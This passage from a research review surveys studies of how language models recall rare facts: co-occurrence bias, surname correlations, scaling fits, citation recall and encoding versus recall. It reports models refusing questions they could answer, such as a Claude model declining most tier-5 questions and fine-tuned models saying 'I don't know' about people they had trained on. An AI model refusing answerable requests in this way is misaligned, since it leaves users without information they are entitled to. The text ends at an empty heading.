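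A model that learns that the film director Yutaka Abe died in Kyoto, not Tokyo, learns nothing about where anyone else died, so the individual facts were unlikely to help with others. A general tendency to give less weight to co-occurrence could have carried over, but the experiment found no sign of one.

Xiao Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models struggle to learn new facts from a small amount of text because they tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them. If they are right, fine-tuning on short statements may be a poor remedy because it teaches more co-occurrence, and its failure in Kang and Choi's experiment doesn't show that the bias would survive every kind of training.

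### An earlier causal estimate

A correlation between co-occurrence counts and answers doesn't prove that the counts cause the answers. France appears with Paris often partly because Paris is its capital, so a model that had learned the capital and one that relied on the counts would both output "France". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate these two explanations in BERT and related models, which are older language models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

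Retraining the models on altered text would have been the most direct test, but it was too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead took each subject's most frequent companion in the training text and compared it with the next most frequent one, adjusting for how often each pair shared a sentence. They also wrote 194 templates in which the usual answer is probably wrong, such as "X is not located in Y". A model that ignores the sentence and follows the subject will still give the usual answer. Leaving out the adjustment, the effect is

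effect = P(model gives the object | it is the most frequent) − P(model gives the object | it is not)

A model that always followed co-occurrence would score 100 percentage points, and one that always gave the true answer would score 0.23. BERT-base scored 18.54, and BERT-large, with about three times as many parameters, scored 19.81. The 1.27-point difference is about twice the standard deviation (0.58) among 25 versions of BERT-base with different random starting points. Only one BERT-large model was available for comparison, so this is weak evidence that the score increases with size. Four sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, scored 14.51, 13.95, 15.18 and 16.52 from smallest to largest, and the researchers saw no clear trend.

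The differences between model designs and between relations were much larger. A version of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, scored only 5.83 when Elazar and colleagues trained it on the same text. It responded more strongly to the wording of the sentence, with an effect of 16.62 for the object that most often appeared with that wording. Across the 25 BERT-base models, the average effect of the subject ranged from 0.01 for questions about occupation to 57.73 for questions about manufacturers.

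The estimates depend on an assumption the researchers could not test, that they accounted for everything that influences both the counts and the answers. The results support a causal role for co-occurrence better than Kang and Choi's do, but all of the models have fewer than 400 million parameters, so the results don't show whether co-occurrence plays that role in models of the size now in use.

### Surnames as a misleading clue

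Wang and colleagues avoided hidden influences by using synthetic data. They studied spurious correlations, which are statistical links that don't hold in every case. For example, many people whose surnames end in "kov" were born in Russia, but some were not.

They created 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. They then linked surnames to particular attribute values. A number between 0 and 1, written ρ (rho), sets the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person gets the value that goes with the surname. Otherwise the value comes at random from all the possible ones. If there are *K* possible values, then

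p(surname's value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*

The surname gives no information when ρ is 0, but guessing from it is right at least 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9.

The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 from scratch on descriptions of 10,000 of these people. In one description, Gracie Tessa Howell was born in Camden, New Jersey, and studies biomedical engineering. Each person had 50 differently worded descriptions, and training made four passes over them, so each person appeared about 200 times.

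They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about 5,000 of these people, along with questions about people who were not in the training text, for which the answer was "I don't know". They tested recall on the remaining 5,000 known people and refusal on 5,000 unknown people. The names of the known and unknown people followed the same distribution, so the models couldn't identify unknown people by their unusual names.

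As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with models of about 100 million to one billion parameters, and the larger ones also got worse. Tying a question's wording to one attribute, instead of surnames to attributes, had similar effects.

Wang and colleagues examined the fall in recall more closely for one model of moderate size, separating wrong answers from refusals. They found almost no wrong answers about known people at any value of ρ. The model lost accuracy almost entirely because it said "I don't know" about people it had trained on. These unnecessary refusals are failures but not frequency-driven errors, so the fall in recall doesn't clearly show common associations displacing known facts.

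A strong surname link may reduce the need to learn the full name. The model could already predict most attributes from the surname, so it would learn less about what distinguishes people who share it. It would then have trouble telling known people from unknown ones, which would explain both the unnecessary refusals and the failures to refuse. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

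When the models answered questions about people who did not appear in the training text, their answers matched the surname's value more often as ρ rose. Whether this is an error depends on what the model was supposed to do. If ρ is 0.9 and the model has to answer, the surname's value is the best guess available. Elazar and colleagues similarly argue that a model that had not seen Enrico Fermi's birthplace in training could sensibly guess Rome because his name is Italian.

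A guess is a mistake when the training text contained the fact, or when the model should have declined to answer. Wang and colleagues had trained their models to decline, so answering was a failure by that standard. But the models failed to detect that they lacked the knowledge, which doesn't show that a frequent association overrode a rare fact they had learned.

The evidence on scale also covers only a tenfold range ending near one billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about models with hundreds of times as many. Size may not have been able to help much on this task, either. The models had to learn 60,000 facts, six for each of 10,000 people, and even the smallest model had more than 1,600 parameters per fact, so lack of room probably didn't cause the fall in recall. This supports the view that adding parameters won't remove every effect of misleading correlations, but it leaves open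 what happens to facts that a small model has no room for. The facts also weren't rare, since each appeared about 200 times in training.

Wang and colleagues also tested methods that detect false answers by looking for signs of uncertainty, such as low probabilities for the answer's tokens, or for patterns in the model's internal activity. They created questions with no true answer by changing the middle names of known people. As ρ rose, the detectors became worse at telling true answers from false ones. The same happened when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on ordinary web text and data about the invented people. Wang and colleagues expect such confident errors based on a theorem about kernel regression, a much simpler type of model.

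### Co-occurrence and confidence in GPT-5 and other recent models

For a test on real facts, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then identified the entities in the question and in that answer and measured how much these overlapped in Wikipedia:

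overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

The questions were sorted into five groups by overlap. In groups with more overlap, the models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and a larger proportion of the ten answers agreed.

In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right one (0.0099). Adve's name had very little overlap with either society (0.0006 and 0.0002). Her profession seems to have influenced the answer more than her name did, much as a common condition outweighs a rare one in overshadowing.

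The rise in confidence is weaker evidence than this example suggests. Two entities that appear in many of the same articles are often related, so answers with high overlap may be correct more often, which would justify greater confidence in them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models become more confident even when they are wrong, but don't say that the confidence scores come only from wrong answers.

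The detection results are stronger evidence because they compare right answers with wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detection method did worse as overlap increased, and most did little better than chance in the group with the most overlap. In these two models, at least, the usual signs of uncertainty are least useful when the question and answer are most closely associated.

The test compares questions within each model and doesn't compare models of different sizes. It shows that confidence still rises with co-occurrence in GPT-5, so scaling up to that point has not removed the link. But the link could be much weaker in GPT-5 than in a smaller model with the same training. Comparing the four models would not isolate the effect of size, because they come from three developers.

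## The view that scale closes a coverage gap

Wang and colleagues' experiment did not settle how extra parameters affect facts missing from a smaller model. On the coverage view, these gaps cause most frequency-driven errors, because a model that has not learned a fact falls back on common names or plausible guesses. A larger model learns more rare facts, so it has to guess less often.

### Trivia questions and a very long extrapolation

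Kandpal and colleagues tested three families of models, with up to 176 billion parameters. They gave each model four solved examples before each question and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one on a list. Larger models did better in every family. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 supporting documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest.

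The test of rare facts used questions from a second set, Natural Questions, that had fewer than 100 supporting documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98, meaning the line explains 98% of the variation). Larger models therefore did better on rare facts too, but each further gain of a few points required multiplying the number of parameters. If the line continued, a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters (10^18) to match people or a strong system built for the task. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion (10^15) as an example, and the estimates also differ between model families and question sets.

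None of these figures deserves much confidence. The BLOOM models span a 300-fold range of sizes, and the higher estimate extends the line by a further factor of more than five million. A straight line also can't describe accuracy over such a range, because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion at about the same time in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023). On their question set, PopQA, larger models improved mainly on popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the two studies measured frequency differently. Mallen and colleagues used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia to approximate its frequency in training text, while Kandpal and colleagues counted supporting documents.

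This difference matters because facts about a famous subject can be obscure. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. The two conclusions are also partly compatible. For example, if a model's accuracy rises from 5% to 10% on rare questions and from 40% to 60% on common ones, it doubles on the rare ones but gains more percentage points on the common ones.

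Models are still far too small to test the extrapolation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, only about nine times as many as the largest BLOOM model. The methods have changed more. Two studies from 2026 cover many more model families, and one replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve that depends on both model size and rarity.

### Recalling scholarly references

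Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 in all. SourceVerify, an automated service, looked up each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues, and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with what it found. Matching details raised a reference's score and contradictory ones lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality measure between 0 and 1.

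The first author co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so his four co-authors checked the service without him. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, usually because the model had got a detail wrong. In this sample, the service never made a model look better by accepting an invented paper.

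The main result is a formula for quality:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. P is the number of parameters and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. P has to be in billions, because the full count would give every model a nearly perfect score on every topic. The researchers fitted the formula to 16 of the 38 models. These 16 are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and they range from one billion to 405 billion parameters. They supplied 3,661 of the references.

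For the rarest topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works), the formula gives a quality of 0.04 at eight billion parameters and 0.35 at 405 billion. For climate change, it gives 0.26 and 0.81, so the larger model does better on both topics even though the gap between them widens. The formula's two coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in parameters makes up for a roughly 1,650-fold decrease in the number of works on a topic.

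That figure depends on S, a stand-in for how often the training text covers a topic. The researchers had no access to that text for any of the models. A topic with more papers may repeat the same facts more often or may contain more facts, and S doesn't distinguish the two. With only 32 works to choose from, a model asked for ten references on school dropout in rural areas would have to name nearly a third of them or cite works from neighbouring topics. Part of the low score on such topics may come from this shortage rather than weak memory.

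The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds 18 percentage points. Much of the remaining variation is between models of similar size. For example, the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average quality scores of 0.32 and 0.05, respectively. Differences in training can therefore matter as much as a large difference in size, but the study is correlational, so it can't fully separate the effects of training and size.

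Comparing sizes of Llama 3.1 avoids some of this problem:

| Llama 3.1 | Average quality | References fully verified | References not verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | 0.32 | 30% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 0.61 | 63% | 18% |
| 405 billion (base model) | 0.64 | 72% | 13% |

The remaining references were partly right, such as a real paper with the wrong year. The share that SourceVerify could not verify fell at each step, so the larger models also gave fewer false references. But quality improved only slightly from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, a later 70-billion-parameter model, scored only 0.45.

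SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references given by Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study. For political science, the model gave nine references, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. This repetition fits the coverage view well, since the model repeats the one famous work it can recall in place of others it can't.

Smith and colleagues also looked up the citation counts of the papers each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Across the ten models with enough matched papers, larger models tended to recall less-cited papers (rank correlation −0.79). Some of this decline may come from the mix of topics, because larger models succeed more often on narrow topics, where even the best-known papers have few citations. Either way, the larger models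 recalled papers that appear in fewer reference lists, as the coverage view predicts.

### How extra parameters could reduce interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. Their account starts from the idea that a model represents each fact as a direction in a space of many dimensions. When there are more facts than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Retrieving one fact then also picks up traces of others:

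readout = signal from the right fact + interference from all the others

The signal grows with the number of times the fact appears in training. The interference depends on how much the directions overlap, which for two random directions in *N* dimensions is typically about 1/√*N*. The model recalls the fact if

signal > 1/√*N*

With 10,000 dimensions the threshold is 0.01, and with 40,000 it is 0.005. The larger model can therefore recall facts with half the signal, including some that appear too rarely for the smaller one to recall.

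The number of facts this adds depends on how the number of dimensions grows with the number of parameters. Suppose that signal is proportional to frequency, and that frequencies follow Zipf's law with the exponent of 1.23 that the researchers measured. If dimensions grow in proportion to parameters, ten times as many parameters would put about 2.5 times as many facts above the threshold. If dimensions grow only as fast as the width of the model's layers, the figure would be about 1.5. The experiment can't show which case is correct, because the fitted coefficients combine several unknown quantities.

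The good fit does not establish the mechanism either. The researchers chose the S-shaped curve because it is simple and stays between 0 and 1, and they say their account motivates the formula but does not derive it. Other explanations in which size and frequency both help, with smaller gains near 0 and 1, would produce a similar curve.

This account implies that common facts should interfere less with rare ones as models grow, whereas Zhang and colleagues predict the opposite. However, it treats other facts as random noise. In an overshadowing pair, the rare and common statements share most of their words, so their directions may remain similar even with extra dimensions. The reference test had no such pairs, so overshadowing could increase despite the improvement that Smith and colleagues measured.

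Even by the researchers' own account, models need a large increase in size to recall the rarest facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average quality of the 38 models, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout in rural areas, below the 0.56 the formula predicts. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and such models did somewhat worse than the formula predicts from their total size.

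According to the paper, a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, though the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far below the quadrillion parameters estimated by Kandpal and colleagues, but the tests use different questions and definitions of rarity, so the comparison doesn't show that rare facts have become easier to learn.

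### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on short factual questions to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are undisclosed. The idea is that facts such as the founding year of a small museum have to be stored, because they can't be derived from anything else. The number of such facts a model stores should therefore indicate how many parameters it has.

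The test began with 1,400 questions in seven tiers, and 1,311 questions remained after a check for ambiguous names. Li used six reference models of increasing strength to assign questions to tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and the weaker Qwen2.5 7B does not. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent for four Llama models (versions 3.1 and 3.2), DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning enabled, and GPT-5.5. None of these was a reference model.

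| Tier and example | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: capital of Norway | 87 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 2: composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60 | 88 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 3: year of the Battle of Hastings | 13 | 31 | 51 | 81 | 97 | 99 |
| 4: research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 5 | 7 | 26 | 57 | 96 | 96 |
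| 5: founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 0 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 84 | 95 |
| 6: founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 46 | 67 |
| 7: country where Tadekho Hill is | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Size helps most where a model's accuracy is neither close to zero nor close to perfect. Going from one billion to three billion parameters adds 28 points in tier 2 and almost nothing in tiers 4 to 7. Going from eight billion to 70 billion adds 31 points in tier 4 and 19 in tier 5. This could also explain why Mallen and colleagues saw so little improvement on rare facts, since the models of that time may have been too small to start improving on the rarest questions.

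Li averaged accuracy across the seven tiers and compared it with model size for 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A linear fit to the logarithm of parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910), and accuracy rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

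The fit would have been worse if Li had not excluded models that refused to answer unusually often and models whose knowledge seemed to have suffered in post-training. Some individual models also fall far from the line. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored as well as the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion. Hermes 3, with 405 billion, scored 46%, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 52%.

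Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models do much better on reasoning tests. According to one published estimate, the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed to reach a given level of capability halves every 3.5 months. If factual recall followed the same trend, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rules out rapid progress but allows a gain of up to four points a year. Scores on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Wang and colleagues also used, were nearly flat over time at a fixed size too, although Li had figures for only ten models.

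These results make it unlikely that larger open models recall more than smaller ones mostly because they are newer and were trained with better methods. This weakens a possible objection to the coverage view.

### Why the test can't rule out inverse scaling

Li removed about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model had answered them correctly and a stronger one had not. Li reasoned that such questions are usually ambiguous. But inverse scaling would produce the same pattern, so the filter would also discard a question if a smaller model got it right and a larger one gave a common but wrong answer.

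Accuracy on the remaining questions can't be evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim, however closely it follows model size. The discarded questions would be more informative. Someone could remove the truly ambiguous ones by hand and check whether the stronger model's wrong answers to the rest appear with the subject more often than the right answers do.

The filter also produces some of the step-like pattern in the table, because Li defined the tiers by what models of increasing strength could answer. The five open reference models were also among the 93 used to fit the line. Their influence on it seems small, because its predictions were almost as accurate for models that Li held out of the fit one at a time (R² = 0.907).

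### How often the text states the particular fact

Li also examined which facts the models tended to get right. Li measured the prominence of a set of institutions and places by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each one. For the most obscure entities, the models gave the correct name 30% of the time and the correct founding or opening year 26% of the time. For the most prominent, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of documents name a famous bridge, but few of them mention when it opened.

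The result agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that how often a subject appears is a weak predictor of accuracy when the subject and answer rarely appear together. A model's coverage of the long tail thus depends on how often each fact appears in the training text, and even well-known subjects have facts that rarely appear.

Names that many people share caused a different problem. The models recognised computer scientists with common East Asian names 23% of the time and those with distinctive names 45% of the time, after Li controlled for citations. Lack of coverage could explain this difference if fewer documents clearly refer to the right person. Information about other people with the same name could also be interfering, which would make the problem closer to the errors Kang and Choi describe. The data don't separate the two explanations.

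### Wrong answers and refusals

Li's main score gives no credit for a wrong answer or a refusal. The paper also reports how often some of Google's models gave a wrong answer. The figures are in percent, and the remainder in each tier is mostly refusals.

| Model | Average accuracy, all tiers | Tier 6: right | Tier 6: wrong | Tier 7: right | Tier 7: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 94 | 2 | 11 | 24 |
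| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 80 | 19 | 24 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 58 | 41 | 22 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 50 | 47 | 13 | 74 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest reference model and helped to define the last two tiers, so its accuracy is too high in tier 6 and too low in tier 7. Its tier 7 results still show how it behaves when it lacks an answer. It gave a wrong answer to about a quarter of the questions and declined most of the others, while Gemini 3 Flash almost never declined. The two models' average accuracy differs by only one point, so accuracy alone does not show the large difference in how many false statements a user would see.

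Refusals can also lower a model's score on questions it could answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% overall, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. In tier 5, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older one. Li thinks the newer model could probably answer many of the questions it declined, but this test can't confirm that.

Other comparisons between developers are less reliable. Li reports that, of the questions in the three hardest tiers that they failed to answer correctly, Anthropic's models gave wrong answers to an average of 11% and GPT-4.1 to 98%. The same passage gives 35% for Gemini 3 Flash, but the paper's detailed results imply a figure above 90%.

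The scoring has had problems before. The first version of the paper, whose code an AI system had largely written, subtracted a point for each wrong answer. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) criticised that version for a lack of basic checks in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. According to the revised paper, they found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the text said it did not. This changed the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 1.5 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters. Li fixed the problem by dropping the penalty.

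The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate comes from the line fitted to open models, so it isn't further evidence that accuracy rises with size. GPT-5.5 averaged 83% across the tiers and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 81%, but neither developer has published a parameter count.

Li's comparison of scoring rules is evidence that larger models make fewer errors. A tenfold increase in parameters raises the score by 15.9 points when wrong answers carry no penalty, and by 29.5 points when each wrong answer loses one point and negative scores are left as they are. The difference must come from wrong answers, so the share of questions answered wrongly falls by about 13.6 percentage points. Li's other penalties give the same figure.

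On these questions, larger open models tend to be wrong less often as well as right more often. Size predicts the penalised score less well (R² = 0.83), because models of the same size differ in how readily they guess. The filter also affects this calculation, which counts all wrong answers, whether or not a more frequent association caused them.

This is compatible with the finding from *AA-Omniscience* that larger models do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Suppose that a small model answers 30% of questions correctly, gets 60% wrong and declines 10%, and that a larger one answers 46% correctly, gets 46% wrong and declines 8%. The larger model gives fewer wrong answers. But in about 85% of the cases where it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, which is almost the same rate as the smaller model's.

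A model may also get a rare question wrong even though it has the fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 60% when it answered directly and 77% when it reasoned first, and its accuracy in tier 5 rose from 34% to 84%. This was the largest gain among 30 such comparisons, which showed an average gain of 2.3 points, and the model's direct answers were unusually poor for its size. But reasoning adds no parameters or new training text, so the model must already have been able to reach many of the answers it missed when answering directly.

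## The view that rare facts are stored but not recalled

When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered Li's questions directly, it missed facts that it could reach by reasoning. Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models in general store more facts than they can recall. On their test, these models have encoded nearly every fact, including rare ones, and most of the remaining errors are failures to recall. If they are right, a wrong answer to a question about a rare fact is poor evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

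### Testing for encoded and known facts

Oasis made their live debut at a club called the Boardwalk. A model that can't name the band that debuted there may never have learned this fact, or it may have learned it from sentences that mention Oasis before the Boardwalk and be unable to recall the band when given the club. Researchers call the second problem the reversal curse. You can't tell from a single wrong answer which problem the model has.

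Calderon and colleagues therefore put several questions about each fact. Two test whether the model has encoded it. Both begin with the text of a Wikipedia article up to where the answer appears, usually about 100 words. The model continues the text in one test and answers a question that follows it in the other. It responds eight times to each, and passes if more than half of the responses that can be graded are correct.

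The test for a known fact is stricter. It has four questions and no passage. Two questions follow the order of the original text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?), each in a formal and a conversational wording. The two definitions are

encoded = passes the completion *or* the question with the passage

known = passes both direct questions *and* both reversed questions

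The model takes the encoding tests without reasoning first, because reasoning might let it work out a fact it has not encoded. It takes the four knowledge questions both with and without reasoning. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it.
- Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning.
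- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning.
- Recall with reasoning: the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with reasoning.
- Inference without encoding: the model has not encoded the fact but knows it with reasoning. For example, it might work out the venue from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

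The facts come from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked facts that seemed hard to guess and unlikely to change, wrote the questions, and searched the web for other possible answers. After the researchers manually checked the facts most likely to be faulty, 2,150 remained. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million responses, which Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded. On a sample of 4,160 responses, its grades matched those of a GPT-5-based grader 98.2% of the time.

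### Encoding and recall at different sizes

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of encoded facts that each model recalled directly.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Inference without encoding | Encoded facts recalled directly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
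| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 74 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts in this test. Gemini 3 Pro had nearly seven times as many recall failures as encoding failures, so encoding every fact would have removed few of its errors.

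Within the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% between one billion and 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. The figures don't support the second claim very well, because a model can only fail to recall a fact it has encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model had encoded over five times as many. It directly recalled 47% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 6% for the smallest model. Recall therefore improved with size, although many encoded facts were still not recalled.

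### Popular and rare facts

To compare popular and rare facts, the researchers ranked the articles by page views and took the top and bottom fifths. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, in percent:

| | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled, including with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

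Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro both encoded and directly recalled, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones, a gap of 24 points. Encoding rare facts as often as popular ones would have narrowed the gap by only about three points, while recalling them as well as popular ones would have narrowed it by about 20.

The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other 12 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma 3 models, which had failed to encode many of the rare facts. The coverage view therefore describes small models well, but the recall view describes large ones better.

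Reversed questions caused a similar difficulty. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions and 74% on the reversed ones. But with four answers to choose from, the models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better, so a model can often pick out a name it failed to produce. A correct choice is weaker evidence of storage than completing the passage, because a model can make it by ruling out the other three options.

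### Why reasoning helps with single-step facts

Recalling where a band first played needs no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason became more consistently right, which counts against the idea that reasoning helps by varying the answers and so giving the model more chances to find the right one. Reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better access to stored facts.

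Gemma 3 was not trained to reason, so the researchers prompted it to write out its reasoning. Its three larger versions then became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to do so consistently. Reasoning did not narrow the popularity gap in GPT-4.1 mini or any Gemma 3 model, but it did in the other eight models. The benefit for rare facts may depend on training a model to reason, but the models also differ in size and data.

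Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how reasoning helps models recall facts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 simple questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and music labels, with up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning raised the chance of getting at least one right answer for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some comparisons for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

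Part of the gain comes from extra computation alone, since each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, but on SimpleQA results got worse when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens. Real reasoning did better than filler, with accuracy of about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions.

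The rest of the gain comes from the facts the model writes down while reasoning, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered Jitari Malla with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, and the model still answered correctly. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of related facts helped more than filler.

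This process can also cause errors, because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

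These experiments explain how reasoning can recover a stored fact, but they do not compare rare facts with common ones. Reasoning may help more with rare facts only because direct recall misses more of them. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, but it recovered a smaller share of the rare facts it had failed to recall directly (about 55%) than of the popular ones (about 73%).

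The size of the benefit also varies between studies. Li's 30 comparisons showed an average gain of 2.3 percentage points, while reasoning added 15 points to the share of encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro could recall. The Gemini test was stricter, which probably explains some of the difference. It required the model to pass all four questions, and a small improvement in reliability on each question can make passing all four much more likely.

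If the main problem is recall, training a model to retrieve its own knowledge should help. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, a model writes facts that might connect the question to its answer, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed, uses them to answer. The first model receives a reward when that answer is right. It then learns to reason and answer by itself. All the models also received a few retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer.

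Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 51.6% to 59.5% on TriviaQA, but only from 18.0% to 21.2% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Qwen3-8B reached 22.5% on PopQA after training, while the untrained version reached 22.3% just by reasoning. Models of this size may not have encoded many of the PopQA facts, which would leave little for training to help them recall.

### Does the test measure storage?

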